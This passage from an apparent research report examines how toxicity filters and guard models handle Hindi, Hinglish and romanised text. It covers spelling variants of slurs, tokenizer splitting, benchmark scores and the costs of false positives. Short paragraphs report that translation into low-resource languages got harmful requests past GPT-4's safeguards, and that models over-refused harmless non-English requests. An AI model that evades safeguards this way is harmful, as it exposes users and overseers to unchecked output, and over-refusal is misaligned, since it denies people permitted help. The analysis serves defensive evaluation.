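Training on more Hindi data improved the classifier on similar tweets but made it much worse on the HateCheck statements. By the end it labeled most of those statements harmless, the opposite of the earlier classifier's mistake. A classifier that never flagged anything would score 0.23 on them.

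Röttger and colleagues blame the narrow range of topics in the tweets, which came from trending hashtags about Covid and Indian politics. The tweets may also have been mostly in Devanagari, while the HateCheck statements are in Latin letters. But the Arabic score fell similarly, from 0.60 to 0.31, even though the Arabic test is mostly in Arabic script, so a difference in script is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

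The share of hateful posts may matter too. Only 12.3% of the Hindi tweets and 22.5% of the Arabic ones were hateful. In Spanish, Portuguese and Italian, 31% to 42% were, and the HateCheck scores fell by no more than 0.04. Since about 70% of the HateCheck statements are hateful, the earlier odds calculation applies in reverse. If the Hindi tweets and HateCheck statements differed only in the proportion that is hateful, a Hindi statement with a score of 0.06 would be about as likely to be hateful as not, and a threshold of 0.5 would miss it.

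The choice of English data also made a large difference, which proportions can't explain. Röttger and colleagues compared two English training samples, each about half hateful. One came from a dataset that annotators had written to fool classifiers, and the other consisted of ordinary social media comments. With 20 Hindi tweets added, the first sample led to a score of 0.57 on the Hindi statements and the second to 0.36. A classifier is less likely to succeed on deliberately difficult text by reacting to single words, and in this case the benefit of training on such text carried over from English to Hindi.

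A shortage of labelled Hindi can make ambiguous words harder to classify. छक्का is a problem only if the classifier can't use the surrounding words, and it can learn to use them only from examples of the word both as a cricket term and as a slur. Another 2,000 political tweets would add labelled Hindi but might not include any cricket reports.

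## What do mixed languages and romanised spelling do to a filter?

Neither an English word list nor a Devanagari one fits romanised Hindi or Hinglish. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) cites a study in which the share of Indian Twitter users who preferred Hinglish rose from 44.9% in 2014 to 56.3% after 2020.

Suppose a user's request opens with *bhai sale mein phone liya, sale ne duplicate bhej diya* ("bro, I bought a phone in the sale and the bastard sent a fake"). The first *sale* is the English word, and the second is साले, a form of साला, which literally means "brother-in-law" but is also used as an insult. If the user then asks for help with a complaint and the response is a polite letter, the pair is good training data. A filter could still drop it at several points, and the weaknesses that cause this error would also let serious abuse through.

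### Language identification comes first

Many pipelines start with a language identifier, a small classifier that estimates the probability that a text is in each of many languages. The pipeline keeps a text only if a wanted language scores above a threshold. If the identifier gives the phone sentence 0.5 for English and 0.3 for Hindi, neither score reaches a threshold of 0.8, and the pipeline drops the sentence before any safety check. An identifier whose Hindi training data was all in Devanagari might give the sentence a Hindi score near zero.

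Pundalik and colleagues deliberately removed code-mixed documents from PARAM-1's pretraining text. They separated documents by language "with high confidence", which they say was needed "to avoid the problem of code mixing". They don't report the confidence threshold or how many documents were lost. This kind of filtering removes both abusive and harmless Hinglish, so it can make a corpus less toxic but leave the model little Hinglish to learn from.

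PARAM-1's instruction data, however, included transcripts of code-switched speech and questions in Hinglish. Much of the Hinglish in its training data may therefore have come from fine-tuning. The abstract mentions tests of code-mixed reasoning, but the paper describes none of its listed benchmarks as code-mixed.

The rule that removed other languages from the Tülu 3 pairs could have either kept or removed Hinglish. A rule that accepts any text in Latin or Devanagari letters would keep the phone sentence, but it would also keep anything in French. A rule that requires mostly English dictionary words would remove the sentence, because only four of its ten words would pass, including the Hindi word साले, which passes only because "sale" is also an English word.

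Some developers add romanised text to their training data rather than avoid it. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes translating English documents into Indian languages, then using a Gemma model to convert some of the translations to Latin script. In an early comparison, translating English directly into romanised text produced more invented content and left more English in the output than the two-step method did. Machine-romanised text may still be spelled more consistently than romanised text written by people.

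Language identification can also send a text to the wrong classifier. If a pipeline has one toxicity classifier per language and labels the phone sentence "English", the English classifier will score a Hindi insult.

### Word lists and free spelling

*Ceasing hate withMoH* (2021) counts 33 consonants and 13 vowels in Devanagari, against 21 and 5 in the Latin alphabet. Writers have to improvise, and they make different choices. If a word has $k$ places where spellings vary, with $m_i$ options at place $i$, the number of possible spellings is

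$$N = \prod_{i=1}^{k} m_i$$

भड़वा ("pimp", also a general insult) has at least eight romanised spellings, from *bhadwa* to *bharvaa*, because people write ड़ as *d* or *r*, व as *w* or *v*, and the last vowel as *a* or *aa*. The forms भड़वे and भड़वों have about eight each, so a word list that needs three entries in Devanagari needs about 24 in Latin letters, not counting typing errors or dropped vowels.

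Each added spelling may also match a harmless word:

| Latin spelling | Offensive word | Harmless word with the same spelling |
|---|---|---|
| *sale* | साले, a form of साला | English "sale" |
| *salon* | सालों, another form of साला | English "salon"; सालों, "years" |
| *randi* | रंडी, a misogynistic slur | the name Randi |
| *gand* | गांड, a vulgar word for the buttocks | गंद, "dirt" |

Of these pairs, only the two meanings of सालों are also spelled the same in Devanagari. The others match only in Latin letters, where some pair a Hindi word with an English word and one pairs two Hindi words.

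A list that contains *sale* matches two of the ten words in the phone sentence, and one of those matches is wrong. It would also flag an ordinary shopping advertisement. If the developer deletes *sale* and keeps *saale*, the filter catches the insult only when the writer doubles the vowel.

Such collisions occur in real test data. *Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of romanised text that mixes English with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil. One Hindi item is a maths problem about brownies at a "bake sale", which the *sale* entry would flag. A sentence in its solution ends with *the*, a romanised spelling of थे ("were"). A language identifier that relied on common English words could mistake that for evidence of English.

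Writers also switch scripts within a sentence. *COMI-LINGUA* (2025), a Hinglish dataset, gives an example written mostly in Latin letters, but with the English words "office" and "traffic" in Devanagari (ऑफिस and ट्राफिक). A thorough word list would therefore need English insults in Devanagari as well as Hindi insults in Latin letters.

### How tokenizers split Hindi

The number of tokens a tokenizer uses for an average word, given earlier for Qwen and Llama, is called its fertility. A fertility of 1 means that every word stays whole. Pundalik and colleagues also measured it for several other tokenizers, including two they had built themselves:

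| Tokenizer | Hindi | English |
|---|---|---|
| BharatGen, 128,000 tokens | 1.43 | 1.51 |
| BharatGen, 64,000 tokens | 1.58 | 1.65 |
| Nemotron-Mini | 1.77 | 1.35 |
| Sarvam-M | 1.97 | 1.37 |
| Llama | 2.65 | 1.35 |
| Qwen | 4.66 | 1.36 |

The two BharatGen tokenizers split Hindi less than English, but the team trained PARAM-1 with a Nemotron tokenizer instead. At the other extreme, *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) reports that a Qwen model split Hindi almost character by character, using 0.98 tokens per Devanagari character, compared with 0.61 for Llama 3.1.

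The comparison has no separate row for romanised Hindi, and romanising can raise or lower fertility. With the tokenizer in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), built for Indian languages, fertility rose from 1.65 in Devanagari to 2.73 in Latin letters. But *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) cites an earlier project, RomanSetu, where romanising cut fertility by a factor of two to four in models built mainly for English. A tokenizer can't use its Devanagari pieces on Latin text, which matters less for an English one because it has few of them and plenty of Latin pieces. The 2.73 figure comes from text in ITRANS, a fixed scheme that puts capital letters inside words for some sounds. Few people type that way, so ordinary Hinglish could give a different figure.

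Low fertility can also hide a problem. An English tokenizer would probably keep *sale* as one token, the best possible score, but both uses in the phone sentence would then get the same starting vector, which the model learned mostly from texts about shopping. Later layers have to separate them using the neighbouring words, such as *mein* ("in") after the first and *ne*, which marks who did something, after the second. साले in Devanagari might take three tokens, but they wouldn't start out with the meaning of the English word.

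### Does heavy splitting lower accuracy?

When a tokenizer splits words into more tokens, less text fits within a classifier's input limit. A limit of 512 tokens, like the one on LilMoo's filter, holds about 358 Hindi words at a fertility of 1.43 tokens per word, but only about 110 at 4.66.

It is much less clear whether splitting also makes a classifier worse at judging the words that do fit. *AdaptTok-Indic* (2026) compares versions of a language model with different tokenizers. The average score on Hindi tasks was 58.5 with a new tokenizer that splits Hindi less and 52.3 with a standard one, while the English score stayed at 68.4. These results don't establish cause, according to the paper, and the tasks weren't about toxicity.

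Comparing existing models also doesn't show whether the tokenizer causes the errors. A tokenizer with high Hindi fertility often belongs to a model trained on little Hindi, and the lack of Hindi could cause the errors by itself. A fair test would be to pretrain two encoders on the same text with different tokenizers, then fine-tune both on the same toxicity labels, but none of these studies does that.

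Fertility may also be the wrong measure. A character-level model, such as the newer Perspective API that Dan and colleagues describe, splits every word into letters, so its fertility is as high as it can be. If it performs better on Hinglish, the problem with word pieces is probably inconsistent splitting. For example, a tokenizer might split *sala* and *saala*, which differ by one letter, into pieces with nothing in common.

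### Early tests of Hindi in different scripts

Researchers have collected Hinglish abuse for years. *Exploring Transformer Based Models to Identify Hate Speech and Offensive Content* (2021) describes HASOC, a series of competitions that released a Hindi dataset in 2019 and a code-mixed one in 2020. Kapil and Ekbal (2024) added about 9,400 Hindi–English tweets labelled as hateful or not. Developers can train filters on these datasets, but they can't measure how much the script matters from a Hinglish tweet that has no Devanagari version. General benchmarks don't help much, because several widely used multilingual ones contain no romanised text (*The Invisible Gap*, 2026).

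For *HateCheckHIn*, Das, Saha and colleagues (2022) wrote 1,130 hateful statements to test particular mixtures of language and script, along with thousands of ordinary Devanagari statements. They tested the December 2021 version of Perspective API and two versions of the encoder mBERT, one fine-tuned on Hindi tweets from HASOC 2021 and the other on Hindi posts from the CONSTRAINT competition. The table shows the percentage of hateful statements each system caught.

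| How the statement is written | mBERT, HASOC | mBERT, CONSTRAINT | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi in Devanagari | 69.1 | 53.5 | 69.7 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.0 | 59.0 | 25.5 |
| Hindi in Latin letters, slur in Devanagari | 0.0 | 58.8 | 9.4 |
| Hindi in Devanagari, slur in Latin letters | 32.5 | 34.4 | 19.4 |
| English in Devanagari | 12.6 | 1.1 | 23.7 |
| English, then Hindi in Devanagari | 49.3 | 46.7 | 66.0 |
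| English, then Hindi in Latin letters | 5.0 | 65.0 | 46.3 |

The HASOC version missed all 470 romanised Hindi statements that contained no English part, including those with the slur in Devanagari, and caught only 5% of those that began in English. It may have learned to treat Latin script as a sign of harmless text. The CONSTRAINT version had the same architecture but did slightly better on romanised Hindi than on Devanagari, so the training data must have made a large difference.

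That better result might come from flagging Latin letters more often, without any understanding of romanised Hindi, since every mixed or romanised statement in the test was hateful. The multilingual encoder described in the previous section often flagged harmless romanised statements.

The row with only the slur in Latin letters is best compared with slur statements written entirely in Devanagari, because slurs were hard to catch in any script. The three classifiers caught 36.5%, 34.5% and 31.8% of those Devanagari statements. Romanising the slur made little difference to the two mBERT versions but lowered Perspective's rate to 19.4%.

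### Recent results on Hinglish

*Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection* (Chebolu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested three existing tools on two Hinglish datasets with about 24,500 posts in total. The tools were Detoxify, an English toxicity classifier; a public classifier for abuse in Indian languages, including code-mixed text; and a set of rules for slurs, threats and targeted abuse. The first two columns give the percentage of abusive posts each tool caught, and the last gives the percentage of harmless posts with slang or quoted abuse that it wrongly flagged.

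| Tool | English profanity | Romanised slurs | Harmless slang or quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 98.5 | 6.7 | 62.8 |
| Indian-language classifier | 48.8 | 12.6 | 44.7 |
| Rules | 5.6 | 54.4 | 5.5 |

Detoxify caught nearly all the abusive posts with English swearing but only about one in fifteen of those with romanised slurs. A developer who tested it only on Hinglish posts containing English profanity could easily conclude that it worked. It also flagged most of the harmless slang, though that figure comes from only 199 posts.

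The rules did far better on romanised slurs, but the comparison may be biased in their favour. Chebolu and colleagues used heuristics to sort posts into these groups, and the rules caught 100% of the posts in the violent threats group. That suggests the team used similar patterns to find the posts and to flag them. If they did the same for slurs, 54.4% is too high an estimate of the share the rules would catch in new text.

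Encoders fine-tuned on Hinglish did better, with a macro F1 of 0.77 on posts in romanised Hindi. Adding the three tools' scores to the encoder didn't improve this. Labelled Hinglish from one source may be of little use for filtering text from another. MuRIL, an encoder for Indian languages, scored 0.94 on a dataset called Hinglish Headlines after training on posts from it, but 0.53 after training on the other Hinglish dataset.

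Large language models also have trouble with Hinglish, though the evidence on toxicity is weaker than it first appears. Across seven tasks and four languages, Das, Parmar and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 68.7% in English to 61.2% on the most heavily mixed instructions. Sarvam-30B, an Indian model, fell from 64.2% to 56.1%. Most models scored below 50% on toxicity, which the researchers attribute to harm expressed in mixed language.

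But according to the paper's appendix, the team code-mixed only the label and explanation that the model was supposed to give, not the toxic text. They also required an exact match with the expected label, so a model that correctly answered in English might have been marked wrong. Three different models, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, have identical average scores at every level of mixing, which looks like a copying error. These results don't show how well a language model would find abuse in Hinglish instruction data.

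### The same prompts in three forms

The clearest comparison of scripts is in Bangla (Bengali), not Hindi. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,049 test prompts, each written in Bangla script, in Latin letters and in a mixed-language version. A model made the romanised version by changing only the script. For the mixed version, the team replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones. The unsafe prompts include insults as well as requests for dangerous help. The table shows the percentage of the 1,351 unsafe prompts that each system labelled safe.

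| System | Bangla script | Mixed | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six language models | 47.0 | 49.1 | 63.4 |
| PolyGuard | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 |
| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
| BanglaShield | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Mixing in other languages made little difference, but romanising roughly doubled the number of harmful prompts that PolyGuard and IndicGuard missed. The mixed prompts probably understate the difficulty of real code-switching, because the team swapped individual words without following the grammar bilingual speakers use. Llama Guard 3 missed fewer romanised prompts than Bangla-script ones, but without its false positive rate we can't tell whether it was better at detecting harm in them or just flagged more prompts overall.

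BanglaShield, an encoder that the team fine-tuned on all three forms, missed almost no unsafe prompts. But its test was easier than it looks, because 576 of the 698 safe prompts were product complaints that the team had turned into customer requests using templates. A classifier could learn to recognise the templates and label everything else unsafe. Such a classifier would remove a great many harmless pairs from ordinary instruction data.

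IndicGuard also covers Hindi, so Hindi filters may suffer the same kind of loss, though it could be smaller. *Script Gap* (2025) tested language models on identical health messages in native and Latin scripts. Their weighted F1 fell by an average of 5.4 points across several Indian languages when the text was romanised. For Hindi, the gap was smaller on these matched messages than on messages from real users, which may also differ in other ways, such as typing errors. Models can often sort medical messages without understanding every word, but missing one word matters more in toxicity filtering, where *sale* may be the only insult in the text.

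## How large is the gap between English and other languages in toxicity detection?

The size of the gap depends heavily on the detector. Yang, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*, tested four guard models on RTP-LX, a set of mostly toxic prompts in many languages. Aegis-Defensive had an F1 of 86.9% in English and 86.6% in 15 other languages, including Hindi. MD-Judge scored 92.1% in English but only 43.1% in the other languages, so a developer who compared the two models only on English would choose the one that does far worse in the other languages.

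### Scores on translated prompts

Yang and colleagues used seven datasets. Three existed only in English, so they translated those into eight languages with Google Translate. The table gives each model's average F1, in percent, over five of the seven datasets.

| Guard model | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 78.6 | 44.3 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 74.0 | 67.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.1 | 52.9 |
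| Llama Guard 2 | 50.8 | 46.3 |

Llama Guard 3 had the smallest gap, about four points. But Aegis-Defensive scored higher in other languages than Llama Guard 3 did in English, so a small gap can mean a detector is weak in every language.

These averages combine languages that have plenty of data with languages that have little. For Aegis-Defensive, Yang and colleagues also reported F1 by group:

| Dataset | English | Chinese, German, Russian | Arabic, Korean, Indonesian | Bengali, Swahili |
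|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 85.0 | 82.6 | 77.9 | 66.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 69.3 | 63.9 | 61.0 | 52.2 |
| ToxicChat | 63.8 | 53.7 | 45.0 | 23.1 |

Scores on all three datasets are lower for languages with less available text. The drop on ToxicChat is most worrying for anyone filtering instruction data, because that dataset comes from real conversations between users and AI systems.

Bengali is the closest language to Hindi in this table, but its score is combined with Swahili's. Hindi is included only in the averages for RTP-LX and another dataset, XSafety. The most direct comparison of English and Hindi is still *IndicGuard*'s, which found nearly equal scores using labels copied onto translations.

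Aegis-Defensive seems to do better outside English on XSafety, where its F1 was 73.1% in other languages and 67.6% in English. But XSafety contains only unsafe prompts, so a detector can't produce a false positive on it. Precision is always 100%, and F1 depends on recall alone:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}$$

The model therefore flagged about 51% of the English prompts and 58% of the others. On the Aegis dataset, which also has safe prompts, it had a high false positive rate in low-resource languages. Yang and colleagues suggest that this over-flagging explains the XSafety result. It may also explain why the model's scores on RTP-LX were almost equal, since most of those prompts are toxic too.

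### Agreement with native speakers

De Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2024) had people rewrite and label the prompts in *RTP-LX* in 28 languages, to avoid copying labels onto machine translations. Professional translators adapted about 1,000 English prompts from Reddit and replaced American references where a local equivalent made sense. For most languages, the team also collected prompts that could offend a native speaker without containing profanity. Three annotators then rated the material for overall toxicity and seven narrower harms, such as insults and bias.

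In May 2024, the team had ten language models rate the same material. They measured agreement with the annotators in two ways, because the simple percentage of matching ratings can mislead. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which a model and the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose the annotators call 90% of prompts toxic and a model calls every prompt toxic. They agree on 90% of prompts, but $p_e$ is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. De Wynter and colleagues used a weighted version, which penalizes large differences between ratings more than small ones.

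The choice of measure changed the ranking. An early version of Llama Guard had the highest percentage agreement of the ten models but the second-lowest kappa. GPT-4 Turbo's kappa came closest to the 0.62 that the annotators had with one another, but was on average 0.22 lower.

All ten models agreed less with the annotators in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, by up to about 10%. This gap seems small compared with the results for Bengali and Swahili, but the two studies define "low-resource" differently. De Wynter and colleagues used the classes from the 2020 paper by Joshi and colleagues and counted class 3 as low-resource, so that group includes Danish, Thai and Ukrainian. Hindi is in class 4, the middle group. They also listed Standard Chinese in class 1, below Swahili, which is almost certainly a mistake and could have distorted the averages.

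In every language, the models were good at recognising violence, sexual content and insults, but much worse at recognising microaggressions, bias and attacks on a group's identity. Many published scores may barely measure these subtler harms. Vergani's *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (2026) summarises a review of 56 studies of hate speech detection, of which only 30.4% fully addressed implicit hate.

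### Have newer detectors narrowed the gap?

The best evidence on newer detectors comes from *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which tested 13 of them on 1,341 texts in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore, and on translations of those texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Three language models labelled the Singlish texts by majority vote, and each translation kept the label of its original. The table shows F1, in percent, for eight of the detectors.

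| Detector | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| Perspective API | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| DuoGuard | 42.3 | 58.2 | 36.2 | 43.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |

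WildGuard was one of the better detectors for Singlish, but its F1 of 2.3% on Tamil means that it caught only about 1% of the unsafe texts, so it would be almost useless for filtering Tamil instruction data.

The newer guard models did far better. Llama Guard gained 27 points in Tamil between versions 3 and 4, but only 6 in Singlish and 1 in Chinese. Qwen3Guard scored higher in Tamil than in Singlish, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored only five points lower.

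These F1 scores don't show how often the newer models flag harmless text. About 77% of the texts are unsafe, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 87%, higher than the average of any detector in the study. Qwen3Guard's 83.3% in Tamil could come from classifying Tamil texts accurately or from flagging too many of them. A developer would need the model's false positive rate in Tamil to tell which.

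The comparison of older and newer detectors isn't quite fair either. About 22% of the Singlish texts came from an automated search for mistakes made by five existing detectors, including Llama Guard 3 and those from Amazon and OpenAI. Including texts because Llama Guard 3 got them wrong would lower its score. But the same texts appear in all four languages, so this selection doesn't easily explain why Llama Guard 4 gained so much more in Tamil than in Singlish.

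The study has no scores for standard English. WildGuard's developers reported an average F1 of 86.1% on standard English tests. This is higher than its 78.9% in Singlish, so comparing the other languages with Singlish may understate their gap with English. But the two figures come from different tests, and the English ones may just have been easier.

Detection is also improving for Hindi. In tests by Bokaei and colleagues, Gemma 4 detected Hindi hate speech better than Gemma 3, both with and without fine-tuning. But in another recent study, by Kabir and colleagues, six language models missed many unsafe Bangla prompts, especially romanised ones.

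The best recent guard models have probably narrowed the gap for text in a language's usual script, but it is unclear how far they have narrowed it for romanised Hindi or Hinglish. None of these comparisons includes the strongest general models of late 2026, which may well do better.

### How often models write toxic text

Some of the best-known multilingual benchmarks measure how often a model writes toxic text, not how well it detects it. A model could reliably recognise a Hindi insult and still repeat it when a user asks. A low rate of toxic output could also come from a model that declines almost every request in Hindi, even if it would make a poor filter because it can't tell slurs from ordinary words.

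*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) is a benchmark of about 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, taken from naturally occurring text. Three multilingual models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, responded to the prompts, and their responses were scored automatically for toxicity. Average toxicity was lower in languages with more resources, but English also scored high, and Russian and Dutch scored lowest.

The accuracy of the detector affects the results of such tests. If a share $t$ of a model's responses are toxic, and the detector has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the toxic share it reports is

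$$m = r\,t + f\,(1-t)$$

Suppose that 10% of a model's responses are toxic in both Devanagari and romanised Hindi, and that the detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses in each. If its recall matched Perspective API's on *HateCheckHIn*, 69.7% in Devanagari and 25.5% in romanised Hindi, it would flag 8.8% of the Devanagari responses as toxic but only 4.4% of the romanised ones. The model would look half as toxic in romanised Hindi, even though the true rate is the same in both scripts.

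*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) describes sampling 25 continuations of each prompt in 17 languages and scoring them all with Perspective API. A low score in one of those languages could mean that the model produces less toxic text in that language or that Perspective API is less sensitive to toxicity in it.

Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, measured hateful responses in Singapore's languages. They gave six models hateful statements, and the table shows the percentage of replies that GPT-4o mini judged hateful.

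| Model | English | Singlish | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeaLLM | 2.89 | 8.82 | 1.20 | 14.64 |
| Mistral | 0.22 | 0.43 | 9.74 | 7.86 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 1.90 | 3.96 |
| SEA-LION | 0.31 | 0.09 | 1.01 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.00 | 2.42 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

Most models wrote more hateful replies in Tamil than in English, but SEA-LION wrote fewer, and SeaLLM did better in Malay than in English. SeaLLM's poor Tamil result is surprising because its developers built it for Southeast Asian languages. GPT-4o mini's near-perfect scores are somewhat doubtful because it judged its own replies.

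SEA-LION's low rates rose to 8.78% in English and 58.42% in Tamil when Hu and colleagues put two examples of hateful replies in the prompt. Without those examples, the model appeared slightly safer in Tamil than in English.

There is stronger evidence that safe behaviour can carry over from English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) describes safety training for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. After training on English alone, the model gave unsafe responses to 1.56% of RTP-LX prompts in high-resource languages and 0.99% in low-resource ones. Training on a balanced mix of languages gave slightly worse results, 2.30% and 2.16%. Refusal may transfer between languages more easily than knowledge of which words are insults, so this result doesn't mean that an English toxicity classifier would work on Hindi.

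Deliberate attacks have exposed much larger gaps. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies. In one of them, from 2023, translating harmful requests into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. GPT-4 is now very old, and the requests were for harmful help of all kinds, not only toxic text.

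The review also lists two 2026 benchmarks for South Asia. IndicSafe tests models on harms rooted in South Asian culture, and IndicJR tests whether attacks can get past models' safeguards in 12 languages. In IndicJR, models were less safe in languages with fewer resources. Requiring answers in a fixed format made models refuse more often without making the attacks less successful, so counting refusals alone would have been misleading. Both benchmarks test models' responses, so neither provides the missing accuracy score for Hindi toxicity filters.

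### Differences in translations and definitions

Test sets in different languages are rarely equivalent, even when they start from the same text. *Aya Model* (2024) translated English prompts that Perspective API had rated non-toxic into 13 other languages, including Hindi, and rescored them. Some languages consistently had more prompts above the toxicity cutoff. The translations may have added offensive words, or Perspective API may have been stricter in those languages. When the untranslated English prompts were rescored, 0.3% of them also counted as toxic, probably because Perspective API had changed since the original ratings.

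Translation errors can be common in languages with few resources. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reports that the developers of the LinguaSafe benchmark cut the error rate of their Bengali translations from 71% to 12% by having language models and people revise them. A benchmark made by machine translation alone could contain many such errors.

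Translated prompts may also make models look safer than they are. *LinguaSafe* (2025) cites earlier evidence that translated prompts elicit significantly less toxicity than prompts originally written in the target language. Airavata's sharp drop on prompts written in Hindi, described earlier, is consistent with this.

Translations are hard to check automatically in a language the checking model handles poorly. Chua and colleagues used a model that turns texts into vectors to measure how close each translation was to its Singlish original. Expert-verified translations scored 72.9 for Malay and 30.8 for Tamil. If the Tamil translations were as good as the Malay ones, the model handled Tamil poorly, and the team couldn't rely on it to find bad Tamil translations.

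How a dataset defines unsafe content can affect a model's score more than language does. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 78.2% on the English part of the OpenAI Moderation dataset and 42.7% on the English part of XSafety. This difference of over 35 points is far larger than the model's average gap of 4 points between English and other languages. The datasets also differ in difficulty, but Yang and colleagues tested the effect of definitions directly by running the models on RTP-LX with each model's usual safety rules, then with rules that matched the dataset.

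| Guard model | Rules | English F1 (%) | Other languages F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | Usual | 40.3 | 35.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Matched to dataset | 53.3 | 51.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Usual | 49.4 | 45.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Matched to dataset | 60.2 | 50.2 |

Matching the rules improved every score, but it narrowed the gap for Llama Guard 2 and widened it for Llama Guard 3, from about 4 points to 10. A reader could conclude that either version handles other languages better, depending on which set of results they saw.

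A broad safety definition can also favour a different kind of detector. According to Ai2's summary of the *PolygloToxicityPrompts* benchmark, Perspective API was better at finding explicit toxicity and hate speech, while Llama Guard could identify subtler unsafe content. For a developer who wants to remove caste slurs, the average score on a test that also covers weapons, fraud and self-harm may be a poor guide to which filter to choose.

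### Noisy labels and a high score for Bodo

Bodo, which has far less text than Hindi, is an exception to the usual pattern. Mustafa and Wu describe results from the HASOC hate speech competitions in which the best Bodo system had an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best English system.

The labels may explain much of this. Agreement between annotators, measured with a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.633 for Bodo and 0.366 for English. When annotators disagree as often as they did on the English posts, some of the final labels will be close to arbitrary, and even an excellent detector will lose points on them. The Bodo posts were also easier to classify on average. The result shows that a small dataset with consistent labels can support a useful classifier on similar posts, but not that detectors generally work better in Bodo than in English.

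Annotator disagreement also limits what readers can conclude about Hindi from any score. In RTP-LX, agreement between annotators averaged 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so they agreed far more in some cases than in others. If Hindi annotators disagree more than English ones about whether a taunt is abusive, Hindi scores will be lower even for a detector that is equally good in both languages. Readers can check for this if a study reports agreement for each language.

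### The missing false positive rates

False positives are the least-studied part of the gap. Of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, only five systematically measured how often systems reject harmless text or requests. On the harmless texts in RTP-LX, one of the five, false positive rates ranged from almost zero for Llama Guard to 40% for Gemma 2B.

Unless a comparison also measures how often a system rejects harmless requests, the system can look safer in another language simply because it rejects more. LinguaSafe reports that Claude gave fewer harmful responses in Arabic and Thai than in English but was also more likely to reject harmless requests there. Whether Claude is better or worse in those languages depends on how much each kind of mistake matters to the developer.

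The highest false positive rates in the review come from filters that measure perplexity, or how hard text is for a language model to predict, instead of toxicity. They block high-perplexity text on the theory that many attacks look like nonsense. Mustafa and Wu report that such filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali requests and 97.9% of harmless requests that mixed languages. These filters could still have scored very well on a benchmark made up only of harmful requests, because it would not measure false positives.

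## What do wrong removals and missed items cost?

A wrong removal deprives the model of a useful example, and a missed item leaves a harmful one in its training data. Suppose a developer has 500,000 English and 500,000 Hindi instruction pairs, and 2% of each set is harmful. The filter has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2% in English, but 55% and 8% in Hindi. These rates are invented, though some real detectors differ even more between languages.

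| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful pairs removed | 8,000 | 5,500 |
| Harmful pairs kept | 2,000 | 4,500 |
| Harmless pairs removed | 9,800 | 39,200 |
| Harmless pairs kept | 480,200 | 450,800 |
| Precision | 45% | 12% |
| Harmful share of the remaining data | 0.4% | 1.0% |

Filtering removes four times as many harmless pairs from the Hindi set as from the English set, yet leaves more than twice as many harmful ones. It cuts the harmful share of the English data to a fifth of what it was, but only halves it in Hindi.

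Pundalik and colleagues fine-tuned PARAM-1 on batches that were half English and half Hindi. To keep that balance here, the developer would have to repeat the remaining Hindi pairs, including the 4,500 harmful ones, slightly more often than the English pairs.

### Why false positives dominate when harm is rare

Each set has 49 harmless pairs for every harmful one. Raising the false positive rate by one percentage point therefore removes 4,900 more harmless pairs, while raising recall by one point catches only 100 more harmful ones. Even if the Hindi filter caught every harmful pair, its precision would rise only from 12% to 20%. Cutting its false positive rate to 2%, with no change in recall, would raise precision to 36%.

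If a share $\pi$ of the pairs is harmful, and the filter has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the number of harmless pairs lost for each harmful pair removed is

$$k = \frac{f(1-\pi)}{r\pi}$$

$k$ is about 1.2 in English and 7.1 in Hindi. A developer who thinks keeping one harmful pair does as much damage as losing five harmless ones should use the filter on the English data but not the Hindi. If 10% of the Hindi pairs were harmful, $k$ would drop to 1.3 and the same filter would be worth using.

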